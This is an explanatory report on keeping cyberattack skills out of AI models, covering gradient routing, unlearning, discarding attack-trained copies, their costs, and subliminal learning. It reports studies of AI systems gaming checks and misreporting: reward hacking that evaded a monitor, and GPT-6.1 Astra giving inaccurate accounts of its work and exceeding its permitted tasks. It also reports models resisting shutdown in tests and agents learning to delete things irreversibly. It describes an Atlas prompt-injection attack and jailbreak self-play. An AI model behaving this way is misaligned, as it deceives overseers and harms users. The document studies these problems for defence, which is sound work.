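They measured performance by a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training, and a ratio of 1 means it predicts as well as the fully trained one. By this measure, GRAM with a module deleted performed close to a model never trained on the subject, even after fine-tuning on a small sample of the missing material. MaxEnt, the unlearning method that Lee and colleagues used before distillation, lowered the ratio at first, but the same fine-tuning mostly restored it.

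The paper gives exact figures for a smaller experiment with a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The removable subjects were story topics such as alien encounters.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
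| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics excluded from their training data, because most of what helps a model predict a story about aliens also appears in other stories. GRAM can at best match filtering here. A module that contains everything specific to a subject may contain only a small part of what makes the model good at that subject.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though with only one run each at the two largest. GRAM stayed close to data filtering at every size. As the models grew, those without a module fell further behind the ordinary model on the missing subject and recovered less after fine-tuning. However, Roland and colleagues note in a post on the work that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

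The greater resistance to fine-tuning is also partly a result of the test, which used about half a million tokens at every model size, although the larger models had been trained on more data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 300 million tokens, about 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues say that their test represents an attacker with limited resources and that a stronger attacker should recover some of the knowledge.

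Ordinary LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter experiment. The researchers trained a main model on filtered text, then trained a separate adapter for each subject. This method is simpler than GRAM and also needs only one large training run. GRAM did better when several modules were on together, whereas the adapters interfered with each other.

GRAM also did better with incomplete labels. When half of the training text had no label, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. This matters because a developer's labels will be incomplete. But the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as exploit code with no explanation. A module never trained on labelled examples of that kind may absorb little of it.

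### What a cybersecurity module would contain

GRAM's cybersecurity text came from research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. The general text included ordinary code in every available language except Lisp. Deleting the module therefore made the model worse at predicting security papers but left it with nearly everything it had learned from code. Roland and colleagues did not test whether any of the models could find a flaw or write an exploit, which models of this size could hardly have done.

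Absorption could be a problem for attack skills too. It is useful when the removable part absorbs attack write-ups that nobody labelled, but that part could also absorb knowledge of memory errors that the model needs for debugging. Deleting it would then make the model worse at programming. If the developer prevents this by labelling only the most specific exploitation material, the main part keeps the general knowledge, and a capable model can work out much of the rest from that.

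Cloud and colleagues argue that routing might still offer a better trade-off than filtering, because it can confine a narrower set of abilities. They accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. Anthropic likewise says some skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

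It is also unknown whether the separation lasts when a developer trains such a model to be an assistant. The main part could learn some of the information stored in the module during that training, especially if the module is on. Shilov and colleagues also expect that attackers could supply the missing material in the prompt, as they can with models trained on filtered data.

### Skills learned through reinforcement learning

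Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of documents to label, so the developer has to decide which weights should learn from each of the model's attempts. Cloud and colleagues tried this only in a toy game, where a tiny network controlled an agent moving around a grid of 25 squares.

The best evidence comes from an October 2026 paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, in which Ward, Hu and colleagues studied reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). They froze a language model and attached two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor checked each attempt for cheating. Flagged attempts changed only the adapter to be deleted, and all others changed both.

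Qwen3-8B was trained on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by rewriting the program that checked its answer. A monitor recognised only one of three ways to cheat.

When the researchers penalised the attempts that the monitor flagged, the model stopped cheating in that way but removed one of the checker's rules in about 26% of attempts, which the monitor didn't flag. In effect, the penalty had trained the model to evade the monitor. With routing, flagged attempts kept their full reward, so the model had no incentive to find a kind of cheating that the monitor would miss. It cheated openly in up to 38% of attempts, but the rate dropped to nearly zero when the researchers deleted the adapter. The model still solved the puzzles honestly about 16 percentage points more often than before training. The routing mattered, because when both adapters learned from every attempt, deleting one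 left a cheating rate of about 22%.

Cheating in these puzzles is a tendency more than a skill, since the model could already rewrite a short program. In another experiment, Ward and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, many of which contained cheating. When told to cheat, the original model did so on roughly 30% of tasks, but the routed model never tried. Deleting an adapter can't have removed an ability that the original model had without it, so the training must have made the model less inclined to cheat. This result comes from a single training run.

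Ward and colleagues also found only weak evidence of absorption. In the puzzles, the undetected kinds of cheating never became common, probably because the model was already earning its reward through the detected kind. They also describe cases where routing fails. If the model only ever cheats, it never practises the honest task, and some of what it learns about that task may end up in the adapter that the developer deletes. Alex Cloud is an author of all four routing papers discussed here, so independent groups still need to repeat these results.

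A developer that trains a model only on attack tasks doesn't need a monitor to sort the attempts. It can freeze the main model, attach one adapter and train only the adapter. Detaching the adapter would restore the main model exactly, whether the training used reinforcement learning or written examples, and even if attack skills overlap heavily with programming. But training a small adapter may not teach attack skills as well as training all of the model's weights. Roland and colleagues warn that adapters may be too small to learn new capabilities on the scale of pretraining, and none of these experiments trained an adapter to carry out attacks.

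Before the attack training begins, the developer has to decide to keep the skill in a removable part. If a copy of the model has already learned to attack through changes to all its weights, it has no separate part to remove.

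## When is it cheaper to discard an attack-trained copy than to clean it?

Even if attack training has changed all of a copy's weights, the developer can discard the copy and make a new one from the master copy. This removes everything the attack training added, without anyone having to find it first, but it also removes anything useful the copy learned in the same training. Whether replacing the copy is cheaper than unlearning therefore depends largely on why the developer trained it to attack and what else it learned.

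### Why developers train models to attack

Developers mostly train models to attack so they can find weaknesses in their own defences before anyone else does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained to test Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. The main danger is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent obeys them instead of the user.

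OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write these hidden instructions. Before committing to an attack, the model can test a draft on a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model then revises the draft and tests it again. One of the resulting attacks was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that the model also found strategies that had not come up in its human testing or in outside reports.

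The company trains new versions of the browser agent against these attacks, prioritizing the ones that still succeed. By December 2025, it had given all Atlas users a version hardened this way. Because the attacker is a separate model, its training helps protect users without giving them a model that has learned to attack.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request to mislead the defender. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model scores the exchange. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Half of the original requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

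Liu and colleagues support this design with an argument from game theory. Let r be the judge's score for an answer, with zero for a plain refusal and less than zero for a harmful answer. The attacker tries to minimize r and the defender tries to maximize it. If they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender must average at least zero, because it could get zero by always refusing. The attacker must already be using the prompts that give the lowest score, so no other prompt can bring the score below zero.

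Real training only approximates this equilibrium, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. Even in theory, the guarantee covers only the defender. At equilibrium, the attacker could be extremely skilled and still lose to this particular defender.

Self-play improved the defender on most tests. The table gives the share of disguised harmful requests that Qwen2.5-14B answered harmfully. Both trained versions also learned from ordinary conversations, to keep them useful.

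| Test | Original model | Trained against fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

### Does the skill carry over to other defences?

A model that has learned only the weaknesses of one defence is much less dangerous elsewhere than one that has learned to attack in general. There is little evidence about whether attack training produces the first kind of model or the second.

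Training against a fixed target seems to produce a narrow attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. It also increasingly won by changing what the request asked for, though it was supposed to only disguise the request. In self-play, where the defender trained too, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks, presumably because the attacker had to find new tactics as the defender learned to resist the old ones. A more varied attacker is more likely to succeed against an unfamiliar defence, but Liu and colleagues measured only the variety and didn't try the attacks on other companies' models. They warn that people could misuse the attacks against less secure models.

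Individual attacks sometimes transfer to other models. Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that strings of text designed to bypass the safeguards of small open models also worked on several commercial chatbots, though rarely on Claude 2. A trained attacker might do better than these finished attacks because it can adapt to a new target.

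The Atlas attacker may depend partly on seeing the browser agent's private reasoning, which it had access to during training and which OpenAI describes as an advantage over outside attackers. Someone who stole the attacker and used it against another company's agent would not have access to that agent's reasoning. But the model would still have had a lot of practice at planning long attacks and learning from failure, which would probably be useful against any agent.

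In self-play, attack skill very likely stays in the defending model, because the attacker and the defender share the same weights and differ only in their instructions. Training rewards the model for writing good attacks whenever it has the attacker's instructions, and nothing in the method later removes that ability. The attacker's success rate falls during training, but this isn't evidence of forgetting, because the defender is improving. The safety tests put the finished model in the defender's role, so they don't measure how well it still attacks. A developer could measure this by giving the model the attacker's role again and testing it against a defender it didn't train against.

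An attacker trained as a separate model is much easier for a developer to deal with. OpenAI can delete the Atlas attacker and keep the hardened browser agent, but when one model has learned both roles through self-play, deleting the attacker also deletes the defender.

### What each option costs

Let S be the cost of storing the master copy and R the cost of repeating any useful training that a restart throws away. On the other side, let U be the cost of unlearning, V the cost of testing whether it worked, p the chance that the skill survives in a copy that has passed the tests, and H the harm to expect if it does. Restarting is cheaper when

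S + R < U + V + pH,

provided that the master copy lacks the skill.

U should include any loss of general ability. RMU, for instance, lowered models' computer-security scores by 20 points or more, and a developer who wants a good programming assistant has to include that loss in U. Judging by the retraining tests on most unlearning methods, p is likely to be high unless the developer checks the particular copy very carefully, and such checking raises V.

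H is the hardest to estimate. It is small for a well-monitored model on a company's own servers, but could be enormous for an open-weight model that nobody can recall. Because most of H falls on other people, a developer who counts only its own losses bears all of R but only part of pH, and will choose cleaning too often.

### Storage and retraining

Storage costs too little to affect the comparison much. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the largest models whose size is public, has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes.

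Amazon's standard cloud storage has long had a list price of about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month in the United States. At that price, the master copy costs

5,600 gigabytes × $0.023 ≈ $129 a month,

or about $1,550 a year. Archive storage, which takes hours to retrieve, costs around a twentieth as much. To resume an interrupted training run exactly, a developer also needs the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. These can bring the total to around 14 bytes per parameter, or roughly $900 a month. A new run from the master copy doesn't need them.

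Few companies publish their training costs, and DeepSeek is the best-known exception. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the final training of a 671-billion-parameter model at about $5.6 million, assuming each processor rents for $2 an hour and excluding salaries and earlier experiments. DeepSeek later said that turning that model's base version into R1, its first well-known reasoning model, cost $294,000, most of it for reinforcement learning. Storing the much larger Kimi K3 for a year costs about half a percent of that $294,000.

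Security adds little to the cost of restarting from a stored master copy. Guarding that copy against theft can cost far more than storing it, but a company has to protect it anyway.

### A test attacker that nobody needs afterwards

Suppose a developer copies its master model, trains the copy to get past a monitor, records the attacks that work and improves the monitor. If the developer has no other use for what the copy learned, R is zero, and discarding the copy costs practically nothing because the master model is already in storage. Cleaning the copy would cost U + V and produce a model about as good as the master model, with some chance that the attack skill survived. Even a perfect unlearning method wouldn't be worth using. If the developer puts the attack training in an adapter, it doesn't even have to copy the whole model.

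The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar arrangement in *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines a future economy that runs on emulations of human brains. A trained worker can make a short-lived copy, which Hanson calls a "spur", to do a task. The spur works for perhaps a few hours and then ends or retires, and the original worker carries on without any memory of the task. What the spur learned is lost, which corresponds to R, so spurs suit tasks from which the original would learn little.

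A developer may want to keep more than the recorded attacks. Practice at long attacks could make a model better at planning or using tools, which the developer might want in its product. In that case, R is no longer zero. The developer can still train a fresh copy on ordinary tasks that require the same planning, which may cost less than making sure the attack skill is gone.

With self-play, R includes the whole of the defence training. This is quick at the scale of Liu and colleagues' experiments, where training an 8-billion-parameter model took about three and a half hours. But repeating the self-play would teach the attack skill again. The developer would have to train the fresh copy against a fixed set of attacks instead, which gave a weaker defence on three of the four tests in the table above. On WildJailbreak, the rate of harmful answers was 50.5% with the fixed set, compared with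 37.2% with self-play. Attacks collected from the self-play might work better than that fixed set, and a developer with more computing power could train the attacker and the defender as two separate models from the start.

### When there will be another round

Defences change, so a developer that needs an attacker once will usually need one again. OpenAI describes its work on Atlas as a continuous loop, in which each hardened agent becomes the next target. If the company keeps its attacker after each round, it can start the next one from a model already trained to attack, instead of paying to repeat the attack training.

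Suppose, with invented numbers, that training an attacker from the master copy costs $300,000 and updating an existing one costs $50,000. Training a new attacker for each of six rounds costs $1.8 million, while training one and updating it five times costs $550,000. Keeping the attacker therefore saves $1.25 million, or $250,000 for each of the five intervals it spends in storage.

During those intervals someone could steal it or misuse it from inside the company. If guarding it costs $50,000 per interval, the remaining saving is $200,000. If a theft would do $100 million of harm, keeping the attacker is worthwhile only if the chance of theft in each interval is below

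$200,000 / $100,000,000 = 0.2%.

A company with excellent security might manage that. For a university group with shared servers it seems optimistic.

An old attacker also loses value. OpenAI trains its strongest models directly as attackers and notes that the attackers improve as the underlying models do. When a new master copy arrives, an attacker made from the old copy may be worse than one newly made from the new copy, even after many rounds of practice. Its tactics may also be specialised to an earlier defence, like those of the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed target.

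A developer can keep some of the benefit of an attack-trained model by storing its attacks and discarding the model. When OpenAI tested the safety of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, it checked that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) from earlier testing periods no longer worked. It also ran new rounds of tests with its latest internal attackers. A file of old attacks is useful for the first kind of test but not for the second, which requires new attacks. A leak of the file would also be less dangerous than a leak of the attacker, particularly once the developer has fixed the weaknesses the attacks exploit. However, if the developer starts again from a clean copy and trains it on the stored attacks, that copy can learn the attack skill too.

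### A product model after a long training run

The choice is much harder when the attack skill appears in a model the developer plans to sell. A company might spend months using reinforcement learning to train a model to write software, then find that it has also become alarmingly good at breaking into computer systems. Going back to the copy saved before that training may remove much of the attack skill, but the company would also lose the gains in coding that it wants to sell.

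R is growing because companies spend more of their computing power on this stage. The final version of DeepSeek-V3 used about 0.2% as much computation after pretraining as during it. For R1, a few weeks later, the figure was about 5.5%. DeepSeek reported that it had passed 10% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, and xAI had already announced that it ran the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. Repeating this stage used to add very little to a developer's total computation, but at the scale of pretraining it takes about as much computation as making a new base model.

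Better methods should make repeating an old training run cheaper every year. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's new design and training with making each unit of computation about 2.5 times as productive as in its predecessor, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. But developers tend to use such savings for longer runs.

A restart also offers less certainty here than with a test attacker. If the model learned to attack from the same tasks that made it a good programmer, repeating those tasks will teach it again. The developer has to change the training, as Moonshot did when it took security tasks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and even that model was better at exploiting flaws than its predecessor. Let q be the chance that the skill comes back in the repeated training. Restarting is then cheaper when

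S + R < U + V + (p − q)H.

If q is as large as p, a restart gains nothing and the developer has paid for the training twice.

Testing costs much less than retraining. Trying each of 240 practical hacking challenges once costs at most $720. Suppose the developer allows ten attempts, tests both the treated copy and the master copy, and does so before and after a short round of fine-tuning. The bill is at most

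$720 × 10 × 2 × 2 = $28,800.

If unlearning costs about $21,000, an invented figure, U + V is roughly $50,000. The table shows how much harm a leftover skill would have to cause for a restart to be cheaper. The smallest value of R is roughly what R1's training cost, and the others are invented.

| Cost of repeating the training (R) | p − q = 10% | p − q = 30% | p − q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | $2.5 million | $0.8 million | $0.3 million |
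| $5 million | $50 million | $17 million | $6 million |
| $50 million | $500 million | $167 million | $62 million |

The harm from one serious break-in could easily justify restarting a small training run. Restarting a very large run would be justified only if the developer expected something closer to a major disaster or was releasing the weights publicly.

A developer doesn't have to decide at once, since it can try cleaning first and restart if the tests find the skill still there. Suppose that unlearning fails in 80 of 100 such cases and the tests catch 72 of those failures. Then 28 copies pass, of which 8 still have the skill, so p is 8/28, or about 29%. Cleaning first costs U + V every time, R in the 72 cases that fail the tests, and H in the 8 that slip through. If a restart is sure to work, this is cheaper than restarting straight away when

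U + V + 0.08H < 0.28R.

With the costs above, H must be below about $400,000 for the $294,000 run and about $17 million for the $5 million run. The numbers for unlearning's success are invented, but trying the cheap option first makes more sense as R grows.

### Saving more stages

A developer can also reduce R in advance by storing more checkpoints. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed this for privacy requests. The developer splits the training data into separate portions and trains a small model on each, and the models vote on the final answer. Each model trains on its portion one slice at a time, and the developer saves the model before each new slice. To delete someone's data, the developer retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last checkpoint before that person's slice. This was 4.6 and 2.5 times as fast as retraining everything on two simple tasks,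 but only 1.4 times as fast on a more complex task, recognising objects in photographs.

The same idea applies to a long reinforcement learning run. Suppose a run has 5,000 steps and the developer stores a checkpoint every 500. If tests on the checkpoints show that the attack skill began to rise at around step 3,200, the developer can go back to step 3,000 and repeat the last 2,000 steps, or 40% of the run, with different tasks. Storing ten checkpoints costs only about $1,300 a month, even for a model the size of Kimi K3.

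Bourtoule and colleagues knew which slice held the unwanted data, but an attack skill may build up gradually over the whole training run. A checkpoint from step 3,000 might already have most of what the model needs to attack, yet score badly because it lacks one last piece. The developer should therefore test how quickly a candidate checkpoint learns to attack, as well as how well it already attacks.

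Companies that train models in separate branches already have something close to Bourtoule and colleagues' separate portions. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models: one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. The company then combined their abilities in a single model. If the combined model had an attack skill, it would most likely have come from the programming specialist. A developer that had kept the other two specialists could retrain that one and repeat the combination, which would take less compute than repeating all three runs, some of which lasted thousands of steps.

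### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a broadly similar decision in September 2026, though attack skill wasn't the reason. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

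Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain described the balance between persistence and staying within limits as difficult. Restarting would sacrifice that improvement, because the same training had apparently made the model both more useful and worse behaved.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. That sounds like a restart from a master copy with changed training. Digital Trends writes only that OpenAI will go on refining the underlying model, which could also mean further training of the shelved version. Either way, OpenAI keeps the pretraining,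 but it is unclear how much of the later work it has to repeat.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and calls it and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol the company's most capable releases for cyber tasks. OpenAI was evidently willing to release a model with strong attack skills behind safeguards, so those skills alone would hardly have kept it from releasing GPT-6.1.

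According to the same document, the GPT-6.2 models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the complaints about GPT-6.1, though it may have a different cause, and these accounts don't establish which checkpoint GPT-6.2 came from. But it fits the concern behind q, that a fault can return if the new training rewards something similar.

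### When the master copy already has the skill

If a master copy learned to attack during pretraining, any new copy made from it will have that skill too. This is now usual for the strongest models, because much of the skill comes with general programming ability. A restart can still remove what the attack training added. In the invented example where attack training raised a copy from 12 solved hacking challenges to 40, a new copy would solve 12 again, so H should count only the additional harm that the stronger copy could do.

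To get below 12, the developer would have to go back to a point before the skill, which may mean training again from the beginning on filtered data. Microsoft AI trained the base version of MAI-Thinking-1 on about 33.6 trillion tokens, using about 35 billion of its weights for each token. The amount of computation in training is roughly

6 × weights used per token × number of tokens,

which comes to about 7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is a little over twice the figure for DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, the training would come to around $11 million, before any reinforcement learning. This is a rough estimate, since Microsoft used newer processors and its prices may differ, and the largest models probably cost far more.

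Cleaning looks better compared with this price. The developer could also clean the master copy once and make all its working copies from the result, which spreads U + V over many models. But if the unlearning fails, every copy has the leftover skill. A developer planning this should spend much more on testing than it would for a single copy.

When discarding the copy and cleaning it both cost too much, the developer can leave the attack skill in place and restrict who uses the model, as companies do with their strongest closed models. A company that plans to release the weights can't restrict access this way, so it has the best reason to pay for filtering the data before training.

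### Withdrawing a copy and deleting it

A company can stop using a model without deleting it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra from its release plans, but it would presumably need the weights to investigate what went wrong. An attack-trained copy that a developer has replaced but not deleted can still leak. Only deletion removes that risk, and it has to include the backups, the intermediate checkpoints and any copies on other machines.

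There are reasons to keep a model. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of all models it releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use. Its reasons included research on older models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. It also worried that a model expecting permanent shutdown might misbehave to avoid it, as some models had done in tests.

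A test attacker that ran for a few days would probably fall outside this commitment. One that a company used every week for a year to test its products might count as significant internal use, and the company would then have to guard it indefinitely. Keeping an encrypted copy on a disconnected machine would limit the risk, and nobody would have to run the model. Hanson's spurs can similarly retire instead of ending, running very slowly at little cost.

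Deleting the attack-trained copy also protects less than it seems to if the developer keeps everything needed to recreate it. Someone who steals the master copy, the attack tasks and the training software can repeat the attack training. In the invented example of repeated rounds, that would cost the thief $300,000, which might stop an individual but wouldn't stop a government.

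## What can carry an attack skill past a restart?

A restart removes only what a copy learned after the developer stored the master copy. The attack skill can still come back if the new copy trains on text the old copy wrote, if it reads the old copy's notes, or if the old copy survives somewhere. Researchers have shown that skills or behaviors can persist in some of these ways, but they have not shown it for cyberattack skills.

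### Text written by the discarded copy

Suppose a developer trains a copy of a model to carry out attacks, and that copy also writes thousands of ordinary programming answers. The developer then discards the copy, deletes every answer that mentions attacks, and fine-tunes a new copy on the rest. This looks safe because an explanation of how to sort a list doesn't teach anyone to exploit a memory error.

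In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning*, which Anthropic presented on its *Alignment Science Blog*, that a model can pick up traits from text unrelated to those traits. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name owls.

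This effect is called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that it also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning steps, and when the teacher's preference comes from fine-tuning instead of an instruction. But the preference mostly did not transfer when the teacher and student were different models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

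### Why copies of one master are exposed

The explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Let Δ be the change that attack training made to the master copy's weights. Take some unrelated output, such as the score the model gives to "7" as the next token in a list, and let J be the list of amounts by which that score rises when each weight rises by one. For a small Δ, the attack-trained copy's score differs from the master copy's by about J·Δ. If a new copy takes one training step of size η towards the attack-trained copy's score, its weights change by

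η · (J·Δ) · J.

The dot product of this change with Δ is η · (J·Δ)², which can't be negative. The first step therefore moves the new copy either towards the attack-trained one or at right angles to that direction, whatever the output is about.

In the earlier example with two weights, attack training changed the master copy by (0.12, −0.15). Suppose the score for "7" rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. The attack-trained copy's score is then 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.39 higher. With a step size of 0.1, copying it changes the new copy's weights by

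0.1 × 0.39 × (2, −1) = (0.078, −0.039).

Both weights have moved the way attack training moved them, although the new copy has only learned something about the number 7.

A model with different starting weights computes the score differently, so matching the score changes weights that have no particular connection with Δ. The argument requires the new copy to start from exactly the same weights as the attack-trained copy did, and after a restart it does.

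The argument covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the teacher's signal at first becomes clearer as the teacher moves further from the shared start, but the student may then recover a smaller fraction of the change. A long course of attack training might therefore pass on a smaller fraction of its effect than a short one. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that the effect weakens when the student copies few outputs relative to the number of features inside the network.

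In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts beyond the first step, using a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. The teacher learned the task through ten outputs. The student copied only three other outputs, on images of random noise, yet it recognised digits with 55% accuracy on average over 100 runs, where guessing would give 10%. On about 78% of steps, the student's updates overlapped very slightly with those that would teach it digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed even this slight overlap, accuracy fell to 10%.

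### Preferences, dispositions and skills

Recognising digits is a skill, but that network is tiny and its student copied raw numbers. Research on language models began with preferences, such as a preference for owls. These are easier to pass on because the student already has the concept of an owl and only has to favour it more. Blank and colleagues found that the preference is mostly one steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations. Instructions that such a vector couldn't imitate didn't pass to the student. If the same limit applied to everything a student might pick up, complicated skills probably wouldn't transfer.

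*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) found that some skills do pass from teacher to student. In each of the four experiments below, both started as copies of the same Qwen model, and the student's training text had no apparent connection with what the teacher had learned.

| What the teacher had learned | Model before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a small random network (share of variation explained) | almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |
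| Counting letters | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the question contains a woman's name | 0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat in a chess program | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

The first two are skills, and the random network is the more impressive because it can't have appeared in the model's pretraining data. A simple linear formula would score 0.27, so the student learned somewhat more than the general trend. But it did so only when it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. When it was trained on the teacher's finished text, it learned the right format for its answers but nothing about the network.

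Letter counting passed from a teacher model to a student through finished text, in 11,000 of the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. With the most common type of adapter, the student gained 16.8 points, or 24% of the teacher's 70.3-point gain. When the adapters changed only the attention layers, the student gained 48% as much as the teacher. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions didn't improve.

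An attack skill is probably closer to the letter-counting case than to the random-network case, because the master copy usually has some of the skill already. In the earlier invented example, attack training raised a copy from 12 solved hacking challenges to 40. If 24 to 48% of that gain passed to the new copy, it would solve about 19 to 25. Nobody has tested this, and attacks need long chains of correct steps, which partial copying may not preserve well.

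There is more evidence about harmful dispositions. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher agent to prefer deleting things. They had it carry out safe tasks, discarded every record that matched one of 25 patterns such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained student models on the rest. In a simulation where the students' actions took effect, 33.9% of attempts ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model. The students already knew how to delete a file, so they acquired only the tendency to do it from the teacher.

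### Is it an artefact?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. They found it with adapters of moderate size, but it faded with very small or large ones and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about its favourite animal when given the standard opening instruction used in its training, but in only 13% without it. The untrained model did so 9% of the time.

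Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this finding, which would otherwise reassure a developer that trains all of a new copy's weights. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every adapter size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest adapters passed on the preference best. After training on about 26,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly.

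Feng and colleagues also repeated the letter-counting experiment on an older Qwen model. Students with all their weights trained gained about half as much as those with adapters, and the French habit didn't pass to students trained this way. So training all the weights seems to give some protection, but a developer that generates training text in bulk shouldn't rely on it.

### Precautions with model-written text

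Filtering the text by its content isn't enough. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students picked up traits even from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences, though strongly for only two of five traits. Limiting how far training can move the new copy may even strengthen the transfer, as penalties that held students close to the original model did in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Liminal training, a related method, holds the student close mainly at the beginning of training. In Kitkana and Arora's test, it lowered digit accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

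The most reliable precaution is to record which copy wrote each piece of training text and never train a copy of a master on text written by an attack-trained copy of the same master. The master can write the ordinary programming answers itself with little extra work. The recorded attacks are harder to replace, because the attacker was trained to produce them. The developer can still use them to test the new copy or to train a monitor built from a different model.

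Restarting from a different model is safer, but traits can still carry over. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen teacher's answers, its letter counting didn't improve. Feng and colleagues found that a Llama student trained on Qwen's numbers named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80% for a Qwen student. Changing the model doesn't help if the training text openly teaches the skill, as recorded attacks do.

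A developer that has already mixed the texts can run the control that Dubiński and colleagues used. The developer fine-tunes one fresh copy on the attacker's harmless answers and another on the master copy's answers to the same prompts, then tests both on hacking challenges. This takes twice as much fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) may offer a check that takes less compute. It identifies what a student has picked up by comparing the change in its weights with directions that stand for words, and it doesn't need the training text. The method suits traits that a word can name, such as a fondness for owls, but skill at arranging memory for an exploit may not correspond to any word.

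### Deliberate distillation

People can also use distillation, which Lee and colleagues used to make unlearning last, to spread a skill deliberately. A developer might train a new copy of a model on its attacker's outputs to keep the planning ability the attacker gained. A competitor might collect a model's answers through its public service to train its own model.

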